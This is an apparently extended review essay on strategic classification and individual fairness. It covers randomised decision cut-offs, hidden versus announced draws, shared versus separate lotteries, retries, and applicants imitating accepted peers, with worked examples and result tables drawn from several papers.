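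Earlier work on the same data supports that narrower conclusion. In *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024) started from a rule that satisfies equalised odds by giving everyone between two cut-offs the same chance of a loan. Under this rule, white applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance, although the first is 6.6 times as likely to default, and a white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance. Small and colleagues replaced these jumps with curves, so that the chance of a loan rises continuously with the score. Accuracy for white, black and Asian borrowers stayed between 81% and 83%, changing by less than 0.02 percentage points. The study does not model people changing their features in response to the rule.

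The F1 score of 0.986 is surprisingly high. Benger and Ligett calculate that on the recorded outcomes for the same two groups, the most accurate rule based on score and race gets 88.2% of decisions right. A macro-average F1 score cannot exceed the share of correct decisions, so 0.986 implies that at least 98.6% were right. The generated outcomes must therefore follow the scores much more closely than real repayment does, although Zuo and Khalili do not explain how they produced them. This probably makes randomising appear to reduce accuracy more than it would with real outcomes, because a wrong cut-off causes more additional errors when the scores nearly determine who repays than when people on either side of the best cut-off are almost equally likely to repay.

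### The law school test

The law school data come from a 1991 survey of students at 163 American law schools. Zuo and Khalili use 18,692 records to predict who will pass the bar exam. The score is the student's standardised final grade average, estimated by linear regression from other features such as admission test result, earlier grades, family income, sex and race. Raising the score by r costs r², so the manipulation range is 1, or one standard deviation of final grades. They use 80 bins.

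| Law school data | Fixed cut-off | Cap 1 | Cap 0.8 | Cap 0.4 | Cap 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.680 | 0.587 | 0.585 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| Worst ratio, decisions | 3.164 | 0.561 | 0.449 | 0.224 | 0.175 |
| Worst ratio, costs | 3.776 | 0.270 | 0.150 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Gap in acceptance rates | 0.443 | 0.476 | 0.470 | 0.399 | 0.350 |

The loss of accuracy is large. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports about eight students who pass for every one who fails. At that ratio, predicting that everybody passes gives a macro-average F1 score of about 0.47. The fixed cut-off beats this score by about 0.21, but the random cut-offs with the strictest caps beat it by only about 0.07, so they lose roughly two thirds of the fixed cut-off's advantage.

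In this model, a larger manipulation range need not reduce accuracy. Everyone in a group has the same costs, so the institution can offset their moves by raising all its cut-offs by the manipulation range. The range affects accuracy only when the top of the scale leaves no room to raise the cut-offs that far.

Several other causes are possible. A cap of 0.4 forces the cut-off to vary over at least 2.5 standard deviations of final grades, and a cap of 0.3 over at least 3.3, so a student's result depends heavily on the draw. Errors in the regression may also contribute. The program also minimises the number of errors, while the macro-average F1 score gives the rare failures as much weight as the passes, so a rule that lets almost everyone in can have few errors but a low F1 score. Zuo and Khalili do not report how a fixed cut-off chosen to minimise errors would perform, so it is unclear how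 much of the drop from 0.680 to 0.587 comes from randomising.

The ratios for decisions in this test are well below the caps, at about 0.56 times the cap in the first three random runs. Zuo and Khalili attribute this to the slope of the regression, since decisions change slowly when the estimated score rises slowly with the features. The distance also combines features measured in unrelated units, such as admission test points and income brackets. The model doesn't specify which feature students change to raise their estimated score, although they cannot change their race or their first-year grades.

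### Parity and the distance between races

In the runs with statistical parity, Zuo and Khalili keep the cap at 1 and vary the tolerance. For their baseline, they choose a separate fixed cut-off for each race to maximise the F1 score under the group constraint.

| Measure | Fixed cut-offs | Ω = 0.1 | Ω = 0.08 | Ω = 0.06 | Ω = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: F1 score | 0.857 | 0.818 | 0.800 | 0.779 | 0.756 |
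| Credit: worst ratio, decisions | 21.58 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Credit: gap in acceptance rates | 0.115 | 0.114 | 0.094 | 0.072 | 0.050 |
| Law school: F1 score | 0.642 | 0.554 | 0.562 | 0.567 | 0.575 |
| Law school: worst ratio, decisions | 12.15 | 0.655 | 0.673 | 0.681 | 0.689 |
| Law school: gap in acceptance rates | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.036 | 0.031 | 0.026 |

The ratios for expected costs in the random runs are between 0.796 and 0.868 for credit and between 0.147 and 0.181 for law school. The baseline ratios again depend on the sample. For credit, the baseline ratio averages 21.58, with an even larger reported spread of 25.87 across repetitions.

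Parity noticeably lowers the random rule's F1 score in the credit data. At almost the same gap in acceptance rates, the score is 0.039 below that of the fixed cut-offs, although the same cap did not lower F1 without parity. The fixed cut-offs have an advantage here because they are chosen to maximise F1. In the law school data, F1 rises slightly as the tolerance shrinks. A stricter constraint cannot reduce the error that the program minimises on its training data, so F1 is evidently a poor measure of how well the program achieves its own aim. Some loss from parity is still expected in the credit data. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* calculated that a lender earns 99.3% of the highest possible profit with a single cut-off for all races, but only 69.8% under statistical parity.

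Zuo and Khalili conclude that their method improves both individual and group fairness. Their distance measure makes this easier. Because race counts as a feature, two people with the same credit score but different races are at distance 1, so their ratio can never exceed 1, however differently the rule treats them. In the two-group example above, the people with scores of 0.55 and chances of 47% and 100% would pass at a cap of 1.

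The law school results may show a slight conflict between the two kinds of fairness. At a cap of 1, the worst ratio was 0.561 without parity and between 0.655 and 0.689 with it, and the ratio rose as the tolerance shrank. Larger differences between students of different races could explain the increase, but so could different regression slopes for the two groups. The differences among the parity runs are also small compared with the variation between repetitions.

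Small and colleagues make the same choice explicitly. They assume that people from different protected groups are too far apart to count as similar, because each group has its own decision rule. They also propose a requirement across groups, called equalised individual odds. If someone in one group has a given chance of acceptance, members of every other group must have that same chance at some score. They describe this requirement as relatively weak, and it would permit the difference between 47% and 100%. A stronger test would compare people by credit score alone. Separate cut-offs for each race could then satisfy individual fairness only if they gave people with equal scores equal chances. The case for this comparison depends on whether equal scores mean equal qualifications in both groups.

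### Limitations that Zuo and Khalili acknowledge

The method assumes that costs depend only on the rise in score and that a cut-off on a score is a suitable way to decide. Zuo and Khalili also warn that estimation errors can hurt performance when the data set is small. These errors affect accuracy more than the fairness conditions, because the cap on the density holds however badly the institution estimates the error rates. But the parity constraint relies on estimated acceptance rates. In the credit test, the measured gap exceeded the tolerance in all four runs, reaching 0.050 in one run with a tolerance of 0.04.

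An institution can avoid using the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs whose running time can grow exponentially with the number of bins, which might limit how finely the range can be divided. Without the parity constraint, sorting the bins solves the program almost instantly, and with the constraint, other algorithms have running times that grow only polynomially. In the experiments, five repetitions took less than an hour. Computing the worst ratio took longer than finding the distribution because it required comparing every pair of people.

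## When the cut-off is drawn and who shares it

Zuo and Khalili's fairness conditions limit averages over all the cut-offs an institution might draw. The conditions leave open whether the institution draws the cut-off before or after people respond, and whether it draws one for everybody or a new one for each applicant. These choices affect who spends money on raising a score, how accurate the decisions are, and how often similar people get opposite decisions.

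### Before or after people respond

The draw is announced if people see the cut-off before they respond, as Zuo and Khalili assume in their formulas. It is hidden if people know only its distribution, as in Braverman and Garg's model.

In the running example, suppose the cut-off is drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 0.7. If the draw is hidden, raising a score by 0.01 adds 0.05 to the chance of acceptance but costs 0.10, so nobody raises their score. An applicant with a score of 0.6 then gets in only if the cut-off is 0.6 or lower, which happens half the time. If the draw is announced, the same applicant always gets in, because every possible cut-off is within reach.

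| Original score | Chance, announced draw | Net payoff, announced draw | Chance and net payoff, hidden draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Everyone between 0.4 and 0.7 is worse off with the hidden draw, partly because fewer people get in. The institution can correct for this by lowering the hidden cut-offs by 0.1, to between 0.4 and 0.6. Each person then has the same chance of getting in as under the announced draw, and nobody spends anything. If scores are evenly spread, this saves an average of 0.05 per person.

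A hidden draw works this well only if the cut-off is spread over a wide enough range. Suppose the institution draws it uniformly between 0.575 and 0.625, so the density is 20. Within that range, each 0.01 of score adds 0.20 to the chance of acceptance and still costs 0.10, so anyone who moves goes to 0.625, where acceptance is certain. The move is worthwhile for everyone who starts above 0.525. People just below 0.525 stay where they are and have no chance of acceptance, while people just above it move at a cost of almost 1 and are certain to get in. This jump in the chance of acceptance is as large as under a fixed cut-off, even though the published rule satisfies a Lipschitz condition with a constant of 20.

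With an announced draw, the same distribution causes no such problem. The expected decision rises from 0 at a score of 0.475 to 1 at 0.525, with a slope of 20, as Theorem 4.2 of Zuo and Khalili predicts. Their cap on the density therefore guarantees fair expected decisions only if people see the cut-off before they change their scores. For a hidden draw with linear costs, the density must also stay at or below the cost per unit of score, which is the cost-based Lipschitz condition again. If the density exceeds that cost over some interval, people gain by crossing the interval, and the expected decision jumps by the cost of the move at the lowest score from which crossing is worthwhile.

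If costs are curved so that the first small steps cost almost nothing, even a low density can produce a jump. Suppose a rise of r costs 100r² and the hidden cut-off is again uniform between 0.5 and 0.7. An applicant at 0.4875 can move to 0.5125, which costs 0.0625 and brings a 6.25% chance of acceptance, so they are indifferent between moving and staying. Anyone slightly below 0.4875 stays and has no chance, while anyone slightly above it moves and has a chance of just over 6%. The institution can remove this jump by letting the density rise gradually from zero, and a range slightly wider than 0.025 is enough for this rise.

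This matters for Zuo and Khalili's test on law school data, where the cost function for a rise of r is r² and the loosest cap on the density is 1. If the students had known only the distribution, a uniform density of 1 would have produced a jump of 25 percentage points. In the credit data, where raising a score is much harder, the same calculation gives a jump of only 0.25 percentage points.

The timing also determines whether randomness can make decisions more accurate. If the draw is announced, people respond to each cut-off as they would to a fixed one. The error rate is then an average of the error rates of fixed cut-offs, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. When raising a score costs only 1 per unit, a random rule can therefore beat the 50% accuracy of fixed cut-offs only if the draw is hidden.

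### Institutions that are still learning

Hidden draws can help an institution that already knows how scores relate to qualifications, but *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) finds that announced draws are better when the institution has to learn this as it goes. In the paper's model, applicants arrive one at a time, and an adversary picks each one knowing the probabilities with which the institution will choose its rule. Regret is the number of mistakes the institution makes beyond those of the best fixed rule. With hidden draws, regret can grow in proportion to the number of applicants, whereas with announced draws it can grow more slowly, so that the extra mistakes per applicant shrink towards zero. The paper suggests that openness lets the institution and the applicants cooperate against the adversary.

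This is consistent with Braverman and Garg, whose institution faces no adversary and knows the whole population in advance. In part of the analysis by Ahmadi and colleagues, people can also move to neighbouring features for free. A gradual rise in probability then cannot deter them from moving, so a hidden draw loses its main advantage.

*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) improves the regret bound for announced draws against an adversary who adapts to earlier rounds. The bound used to grow roughly as T^(3/4) for T applicants, and now grows as √T. For 10,000 applicants, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls from 1,000 extra mistakes to 100.

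One of their methods applies when some candidate rule makes no mistakes. The institution normally picks at random among the rules that have not yet failed, but occasionally it accepts an applicant automatically. This removes any reason to change features, so the institution sees the original ones. With 10,000 applicants and 1,000 candidate rules, about 2.6% of applicants would get in this way. The institution learns faster, but two identical applicants who arrive one after the other can get opposite decisions.

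People may also have to guess the current rule from earlier ones. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies people who respond to a weighted sum of past rules. Suppose a college draws a new cut-off between 0.5 and 0.7 every year, and applicants know only that the last three were 0.52, 0.60 and 0.66. If they treat these as equally likely, an applicant at 0.57 seems to gain 0.33 in admission chance by reaching 0.60. The effort of getting there offsets a gain of 0.30, so the applicant moves. This is a mistake, because the true gain is only 0.15. The expected decision also jumps again, from 33% just below a score of 0.567 to 50% just above it.

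### One cut-off for everybody or one each

Suppose the hidden cut-off lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The applicants at 0.499 and 0.501 have chances of 49.5% and 50.5%. If both face the same cut-off, they get opposite decisions only when it falls between their scores, which happens 1% of the time. If each has a separate cut-off, they get opposite decisions whenever one succeeds and the other fails. For chances p and q, the probability of this is

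p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq,

which comes to about 50% here. In nearly half of those cases the lower scorer gets in and the higher scorer doesn't. A shared cut-off can never reverse the order in this way.

The condition on expected decisions cannot tell the two arrangements apart, because it compares |E f(x) − E f(x')|, the gap between two averages, and this gap is 0.01 in both. Wu and colleagues use a stricter condition for rules that an institution draws at random,

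E |f(x) − f(x')| ≤ α · d(x, x') + β.

The absolute value is now inside the average, so the left side is the probability that the two people get opposite decisions. This probability is never smaller than the difference between their chances of a favorable decision.

Wu and colleagues prove that a shared draw achieves this minimum. The decision-maker takes any randomised rule that accepts x with probability f(x), draws one number r between 0 and 1 for everybody, and accepts everyone with f(x) ≥ r. Two people x and x' get opposite decisions only if r falls between their probabilities, which happens with probability |f(x) − f(x')|. If the randomised rule satisfied the condition, the drawn rules do too, with the same α and β. The draw must be continuous because no finite list of yes-or-no rules can be perfectly fair, but rounding r to three decimal places adds at most 0.001 to β.

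### Four arrangements with the same chances

The table combines the two choices. The announced cut-offs lie between 0.5 and 0.7, and the hidden ones between 0.4 and 0.6, so each person has the same chance of acceptance in every row.

| Draw | Who moves | Who pays | Applicants at 0.499 and 0.501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| announced, shared | everyone less than 0.1 below the cut-off | those who move, up to 1 each | opposite decisions in 1% of draws, when the higher scorer gets in at a cost of about 1 |
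| announced, separate | everyone less than 0.1 below their own cut-off | those who move, up to 1 each | opposite decisions about 50% of the time |
| hidden, shared | nobody | nobody | opposite decisions in 1% of draws |
| hidden, separate | nobody | nobody | opposite decisions about 50% of the time |

The condition on expected costs also fails to distinguish shared from separate cut-offs. In both announced arrangements, each applicant can expect to spend about 0.25. With a shared cut-off, the amounts they actually spend differ by only 0.02 on average, because they usually have to climb to the same point. With separate cut-offs, the average difference is about 0.33. Even if both get in, one may have had to climb to 0.51 and the other to 0.59.

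Once the institution draws and announces a shared cut-off, it is fixed for everyone in that round. If this year's cut-off is 0.64, the applicants at 0.539 and 0.541 get opposite decisions, and the successful one incurs a cost of 0.99. Every round has such a jump, as it would with a permanent cut-off, except that nobody knows in advance where it will be. This uncertainty may satisfy people who think about their prospects before the draw, but it offers little to the applicant at 0.539, who may apply only once.

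Zuo and Khalili do not discuss whether people share a cut-off, and their formulas work either way. Their decision algorithm, however, draws a new cut-off for each person. This fits their formulas only if each applicant learns their own cut-off in time to respond to it. Read literally, the algorithm draws the cut-off after it receives the person's features, so applicants would know only the distribution it is drawn from.

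Geary and Gouk's model explicitly has the institution draw a new rule for every prediction, and people respond without seeing it. They maximise their average chance of acceptance minus the cost of changing their features. Geary and Gouk prove that the best random rule is never less accurate than the best fixed one. The proof also holds when one hidden draw applies to everyone. Each person cares only about their own chance of acceptance, so people respond as they would to separate draws, and the expected number of errors is the same.

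Geary and Gouk also ask whether an institution needs more data to learn a good random rule than to learn a good fixed one. Their answer is no. With probability at least 1 − δ, a rule learned from n examples has an error rate above the best possible by at most

2 × (complexity of the fixed rules) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The complexity here measures how well the fixed rules can fit random labels. Mixing rules doesn't increase it, because an average of several rules cannot fit random labels better than the best of them. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.012. One step of the published proof assumes without justification that a single pattern of responses is the worst case for every possible sample, so the exact bound deserves some caution.

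### A compromise between sharing and separating

Institutions may still prefer separate draws, because a shared draw makes the number of successful applicants unpredictable. Suppose 1,000 applicants have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. With one hidden cut-off between 0.4 and 0.6, anywhere from 400 to 600 of them may get in. With separate cut-offs, the number stays close to 500, because high and low cut-offs largely cancel out.

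In 2019 Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan proposed a method that keeps totals stable by assigning nearly independent cut-offs to different small sets of features. Wu and colleagues prove that this method can be almost as unfair as possible. For any number of people, they construct a case in which everyone is very similar and the original randomised rule treats them fairly, giving each person a chance of about one half of a positive decision. Under the 2019 method, every pair of these people has close to a 50% chance of receiving opposite decisions.

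To get some of both advantages, Wu and colleagues first sort people at random into buckets, in such a way that two people end up in different buckets with a probability equal to their distance. Computer scientists call this *locality-sensitive hashing*. Each bucket then gets its own cut-off. For two people with chances p ≤ q at distance d, the probability of opposite decisions is, apart from a small rounding error,

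(1 − d)(q − p) + d(p + q − 2pq) = (q − p) + 2p(1 − q) · d.

The product p(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, so the method raises the constant α by at most 1/2.

In the running example, the buckets could be score bands 0.01 wide, with a random starting point. Two people whose scores are 0.002 apart then fall into different bands 20% of the time.

| Who shares a cut-off | Opposite decisions for 0.499 and 0.501 | Typical deviation from 500 acceptances |
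|---|---|---|
| everybody | 1% | 58 |
| people in the same band | 11% | 18 |
| nobody | 50% | 6 |

The deviations in the last column are standard deviations. Wider bands would bring the result closer to that of a shared cut-off.

These guarantees concern what people can expect before the draw. Once drawn, a rule is fixed and separates some neighbours with certainty. Wu and colleagues therefore also bound the share of close pairs that a drawn rule separates. In their example, where the original rule satisfies the condition for α = 1 and β = 0, there is at least a 75% chance that the drawn rule gives identical decisions to at least 76% of the pairs within a distance of 0.05. An institution can also sort people into buckets using different features from the ones it uses to predict who is qualified. It could leave out race, for example, so that race plays no part in deciding who shares a cut-off.

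If a drawn cut-off stays in use for a long time, later applicants can work it out from earlier decisions and respond as if the institution had announced it. To keep a shared cut-off hidden, the institution has to collect everyone's features before drawing a new one for each round of applications. Drawing a separate cut-off for each person avoids this problem, because one person's result gives no information about the next person's cut-off.

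### Objections to deciding by lot

Many people feel that identical applicants should get identical decisions, and Braverman and Garg note that the law may require this. Drawing a separate cut-off for each applicant violates this principle. A shared cut-off satisfies it within a round, although the same applicant might have failed a year earlier. An institution under such a requirement can therefore use a shared random cut-off if the law allows it to treat each round as a separate decision.

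Some critics go further and consider it unfair if another draw would have changed a person's result. This objection applies to shared cut-offs too. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) replies with an argument from the philosopher John Broome. When there is not enough of a resource for everyone with a claim to it, giving each of them a chance respects their claims. A fixed cut-off gives everyone below it no chance. The argument is strongest for resources such as university places or organs for transplant. It is weaker for loans, since a bank can often lend to everyone who seems likely to repay. The argument does not favour either shared or separate draws, because a person's chance is the same under both.

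A more practical problem is that people can try repeatedly. Wu and colleagues point out that a randomised rule that is right about each person 99% of the time will probably make a mistake within a few hundred attempts. If an unqualified applicant has a 1% chance of being accepted each time and the draws are independent, the chance of being accepted at least once in 100 attempts is 63%.

Retries can also bring manipulation back. Suppose the hidden cut-off lies between 0.4 and 0.6, raising a score costs 10 per unit, and each person pays that cost once but may apply several times, with a new cut-off each time. With one or two attempts, nobody has a reason to raise their score. With three, a small increase near 0.4 improves the overall chance of getting in by more than it costs. People just above 0.391 then move to about 0.437 and have a 46% chance of getting in at least once, while people just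 below 0.391 stay where they are and have no chance.

Trying again brings no advantage if the institution uses the same cut-off for every attempt in a round, or fixes a separate cut-off for each person in advance. Assigning cut-offs to narrow bands of scores is less safe, because someone rejected at 0.50 could move into the next 0.01 band for at most 0.10 and get a new draw with roughly even odds of acceptance. Very small bands, as in the method of Cotter and colleagues, make a new draw even easier to get. With wider bands, people usually have to change their features more to reach a new cut-off.

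### Noise as a substitute

Braverman and Garg suggest applying a fixed rule to noisy features, such as a test score that depends partly on how well a student slept. This avoids both an explicit lottery and the temptation to abandon one. In their two-feature example, if the unqualified people appear qualified half the time, a fixed rule that accepts everyone who appears qualified is as accurate as the random rule it replaces.

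The amount of noise needed depends on how quickly the chance of acceptance rises with the true score. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, that chance rises by at most 1/(σ√(2π)) per unit of score. If raising the score costs 10 per unit, a standard deviation of about 0.04 is enough to stop people from changing their features.

Noise of this kind formally meets the requirement that identical features receive identical decisions, because the institution applies one fixed rule to the features it sees. But of two students with equal ability, one may have slept worse than the other, so near the cut-off they can get opposite results about half the time, as they would if a separate cut-off were drawn for each. Noise can also be shared, as when an unusually hard exam paper lowers everyone's marks equally. This has the same effect as raising a shared cut-off, and the two students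 get the same decision.

People's own mistakes are another source of noise. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that if everyone responded exactly to a fixed cut-off, scores would pile up right at it and leave a gap just below. Real data often lack this pattern. American credit scores from 2003 show no jump at the common cut-off of 620, although lenders also consider other information. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds to the next half star. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did pile up at the cut-offs until 2012, because teachers who knew the cut-offs adjusted marks. The pattern disappeared after grading was reformed.

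Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore propose a model in which each person responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. The distribution of changed features then shifts smoothly when the institution adjusts its rule, and the most accurate cut-off places a lower social burden on qualified people than the standard model predicts. In the running example, suppose each person misjudges the cut-off by up to 0.05 in either direction, with all errors equally likely. The most accurate published cut-off then falls from 0.6 to about 0.54, and the social burden is 0.52 instead of 0.72.

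But this smoothness across the population as a whole does not make the rule individually fair. In the same example, with the cut-off still at 0.6, the chance of acceptance now rises gradually from zero at an original score of 0.5 to one half at 0.55, so the old jump at 0.5 is gone. The chance then stays at one half up to 0.6, because half of the people in this range underestimate the cut-off and fall short. At 0.6 it jumps to 1, since people who start there get in whatever they believe. Because of these mistakes, an applicant at 0.55 also spends 0.50 on average for an even chance, whereas a hidden random cut-off between 0.4 and 0.6 would give the same applicant a 75% chance without spending anything.

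## Imitating people who were accepted

Applicants who don't know an institution's cut-off can often see who got in. Lv and colleagues argue that individual fairness gives them a reason to copy those people. If an institution promises similar treatment to similar applicants, a rejected person can try to become similar to someone it has accepted. Whether this works depends on who else applied and what decision they got. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2025) had already let one person's manipulation affect another's result. Lv and colleagues add that a fairness requirement can create this dependence between applicants.

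### Equal decisions within a fixed distance

Instead of a Lipschitz condition, the paper requires equal decisions for people whose changed features are close together:

f(x'ᵢ) = f(x'ⱼ) whenever d(x'ᵢ, x'ⱼ) ≤ δ.

People further apart than δ may get any decisions at all.

In the running example, δ is 0.05, the cut-off is 0.6 and raising a score costs 10 per unit. Suppose three people apply: P with a score of 0.62, Q with 0.53 and R with 0.46. No two scores are within 0.05 of each other, so the institution can accept P and reject the others without violating the condition.

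If the institution keeps its promise and P's acceptance stands, Q no longer has to reach 0.6. Moving to 0.57 brings Q within 0.05 of P and costs 0.40 instead of 0.70. Reaching the cut-off would cost R 1.40 and getting close to P would cost 1.10, both too much for R. But once Q is accepted at 0.57, R can move to 0.52 at a cost of 0.60 and claim the same treatment as Q.

Lv and colleagues argue that a function of only a person's own features and the rule cannot describe this kind of behaviour. Their proof compares two populations that contain the same person and face the same rule, but only one includes an accepted applicant whom that person could copy. In the example, R's best move depends on whether Q has applied.

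The promise doesn't guarantee that Q is accepted, because it requires only equal decisions and the institution could comply by rejecting both P and Q. Copying is therefore safest when P's acceptance is final. For example, a college that admitted students last year would find it awkward to turn away someone just like them.

### How the condition spreads along a chain

R's route into the institution shows how the requirement extends from one neighbour to the next. If scores cover the whole scale without gaps, the institution must accept everybody or reject everybody.

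Randomising does not help, because if neighbours must have equal chances of acceptance, everyone in the chain must still have the same chance. A Lipschitz condition avoids this because it allows small differences between neighbours, and these can add up. With a constant of 5, each step of 0.05 may change the chance of acceptance by up to 0.25, so four steps are enough to go from certain rejection to certain acceptance.

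For the condition to hold exactly, the population must therefore have gaps wider than δ. A fixed cut-off creates such a gap if people respond only to it. In the running example, nobody ends up between 0.5 and 0.6, so a rule with δ = 0.05 has no violations. But the promise gives people a reason to enter the gap. Someone who starts at 0.47 can move to 0.55 at a cost of 0.80 and be within 0.05 of the people at 0.6. If the institution accepts that person, others can move to within 0.05 of 0.55, and so on down the scale. This supports the paper's central claim, because a rule that looks fair when people ignore the promise stops being fair once they act on it.

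In the paper's tests on German credit data, the smallest radius is set so that 5% of all pairs fall within it. In a data set of 1,000 people, each person then has about 50 neighbours on average, so chains of neighbours probably connect most people. Lv and colleagues therefore penalise violations of fairness rather than forbid them.

### The imitation response and the training method

In the model, each person sees only some of the people whom the rule accepts. The paper tries three kinds of visibility:

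- A person sees every accepted applicant within a fixed distance, as when loan applicants know the profiles of similar borrowers.
- A person sees the k accepted applicants who are nearest on a few conspicuous features, such as exam patterns.
- A person sees an accepted applicant at distance d with probability ρ · exp(−d²/σ²), which represents word of mouth and online forums. At a distance of σ, this probability is 37% of its maximum ρ.

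Anyone who sees no accepted applicant keeps their current features. Everyone else chooses an accepted applicant they can see, and new features within δ of that applicant's, to get the highest net payoff.

The institution simulates these moves during training. Because it can't know exactly who sees whom, it replaces 20% of each person's visible peers with other accepted people chosen at random. It then looks for the rule that minimises

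average prediction loss on changed features + λ · average of |f(x'ᵢ) − f(xⱼ)|,

where the second average covers all pairs with d(x'ᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ δ, and λ sets the weight of fairness. The loss compares each prediction with the person's true label, which imitation does not alter, so the model treats imitation as gaming.

The penalty compares one person's changed features with another person's original ones. Suppose the cut-off is 0.6, one applicant has moved to 0.60 and another began at 0.56. The pair counts as a violation even if the second applicant also moved to 0.60 and got in. The paper's fairness gap, which is the share of such pairs with different decisions, makes the same comparison, so it only roughly measures how often similar people end up with different decisions.

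### What the experiments found

Lv and colleagues compare two ways of training a linear rule on seven data sets. Standard training assumes that each person responds freely to the rule, while imitation training assumes that people copy visible peers. Both rules have the same costs and the same kind of fairness penalty. They also test the rules on a population in which half the people imitate, and on one in which random noise disturbs free responses. All results are averages over ten random seeds.

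Four data sets concern people: income in the Adult census data, credit card default, German credit risk and diabetes. The other three concern spam, phishing addresses and fraud in simulated mobile payments. Spammers have no obvious claim to be treated like the senders of the legitimate messages they copy, so these three data sets test the technique more than the fairness argument.

Wizwand's *Strategic Classification on Synthetic* (2026), a page on a site that collects benchmark results, and its counterparts for Adult, Credit, German, Spam and PhiUSIIL, the phishing data, give the paper's accuracies in per cent:

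| Data set | Standard training, free response | Standard training, imitation | Imitation training, free response | Imitation training, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic payments | 83.1 | 75.9 | 82.6 | 86.1 |
| Adult | 79.6 | 74.1 | 78.9 | 83.2 |
| Credit card default | 77.5 | 71.0 | 78.3 | 84.0 |
| German credit | 75.1 | 69.4 | 75.8 | 80.4 |
| Spam | 85.1 | 79.9 | 84.8 | 90.6 |
| Phishing | 83.0 | 78.0 | 82.9 | 88.9 |

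According to the paper's text, the typical loss for standard training is 2 to 4% when people imitate. The losses in the table are larger, between 5.1 and 7.1 percentage points. When half the people imitate, the loss is 1 to 2% according to the text, but on these six data sets it was between 3.5 and 4.8 points.

Under free responses, where nobody imitates, imitation training is at most 0.7 points less accurate than standard training, and it is slightly more accurate on the two credit data sets. When people imitate, it is 9 to 13 points more accurate. An institution unsure how people will respond would do well to choose imitation training, if real imitation resembles the simulation.

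That proviso matters because the test uses the same model of imitation as the training. Lv and colleagues attribute the advantage to a better match between assumed and actual behaviour, but this cannot fully explain it, because the rule for imitators is 3 to 6 points more accurate than the rule for free responders even when each faces the behaviour it was trained for. Possibly the simulated moves also carry information about who is qualified, for example if qualified and unqualified people tend to find different peers to copy. If so, part of the gain depends on how the simulation moves people and might not carry over to real applicants.

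When people imitate, the fairness gap on the synthetic data is 0.102 with standard training and 0.051 with imitation training. According to Wizwand, the gap falls from 0.221 to 0.142 on the German data and from 14.8% to 8.4% on the phishing data. With imitation training, about one close pair in seven on the German data still gets different decisions.

Imitation also narrows the gap for standard training. On the German data, the gap falls from 0.284 under free responses to 0.221, while accuracy drops by almost six points. Imitators move into areas where the rule accepts nearly everyone, so they get the same decisions as their new neighbours. A lower gap after people move is thus weak evidence that the rule treats people better.

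Lv and colleagues also test rules on a kind of visibility they were not trained for. A rule trained with one fixed kind loses accuracy and has a wider fairness gap when tested on another. Randomly replacing visible peers during training keeps accuracy steadier but hardly affects the fairness gap.

### Why imitators get in more often

The paper also measures how often people whom the rule initially rejects are accepted after changing their features. Imitators succeed more often than free responders with all three kinds of visibility and both cost measures, and the gap grows with δ. Lv and colleagues conclude that imitation lets people manipulate more effectively.

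Imitating can't leave people better off than responding freely if they know the rule and face the same costs either way. A free responder can choose any features, including those an imitator would choose, and gets the same net payoff from the same move. So if someone would be accepted by imitating but not by responding freely, imitating must cost them at least 1, the value of acceptance. Otherwise, they would have made the same move as a free responder.

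The procedure in the paper's appendix suggests how this can happen. A person who sees an accepted peer picks the best point within δ of that peer, and may stay put only if they are already that close. If R, at 0.46, sees P at 0.62, and the cut-off of 0.6 applies without any promise, R has to choose a score between 0.57 and 0.67. Moving to 0.57 costs 1.10 and doesn't get R accepted, while moving to 0.60 costs 1.40 and does. R therefore moves to 0.60, for a net payoff of −0.40. A free responder would have stayed at 0.46 with a payoff of zero.

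Such moves could be common in the simulations. If people see their k nearest accepted peers, everyone has somebody to copy, however far away. The stated costs are also very high for long moves. One of the two cost measures is the plain distance between standardised features, so a free responder would move a distance of at most 1 to get in, while the smallest δ in the comparison is 4.

But the missing option to decline does not explain why the lead grows with δ. If δ were 0.2 in the example, R would be close enough to P without moving. One formula in the paper measures δ from the imitator's own starting point instead of the peer's features. If the simulations followed that formula, a larger δ would allow longer moves, which would fit the result. An imprecise search for the best free response could also contribute.

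The experiment also differs from the argument in why people imitate. In the simulation, people imitate by assumption, whatever the institution has promised. The linear rules use only each person's own features, so coming within δ of an accepted peer does not itself get anyone in. The experiments show what happens to a rule if people imitate, but they don't test whether a promise of individual fairness would make them do so.

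### Where limited knowledge makes copying plausible

Copying makes more sense for people who can't work out their best response. In *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2021) note that banks rarely publish their full scoring rules, so people learn from friends who have already applied. In their model, people fit a linear rule to their peers' features and scores, then choose the best response to that estimate.

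Applicants who learn about a rule from their peers' results can learn only about features that vary among those peers. If nobody in an applicant's circle has savings, the applicant can't learn from their results how much savings count, and won't save even if saving would help most. Groups with different circles therefore respond differently to the same rule. Bechavod and colleagues prove that some groups can become less qualified under a rule designed to maximize total improvement across groups. Lv and colleagues instead model applicants who copy other people's features rather than learn from their results.

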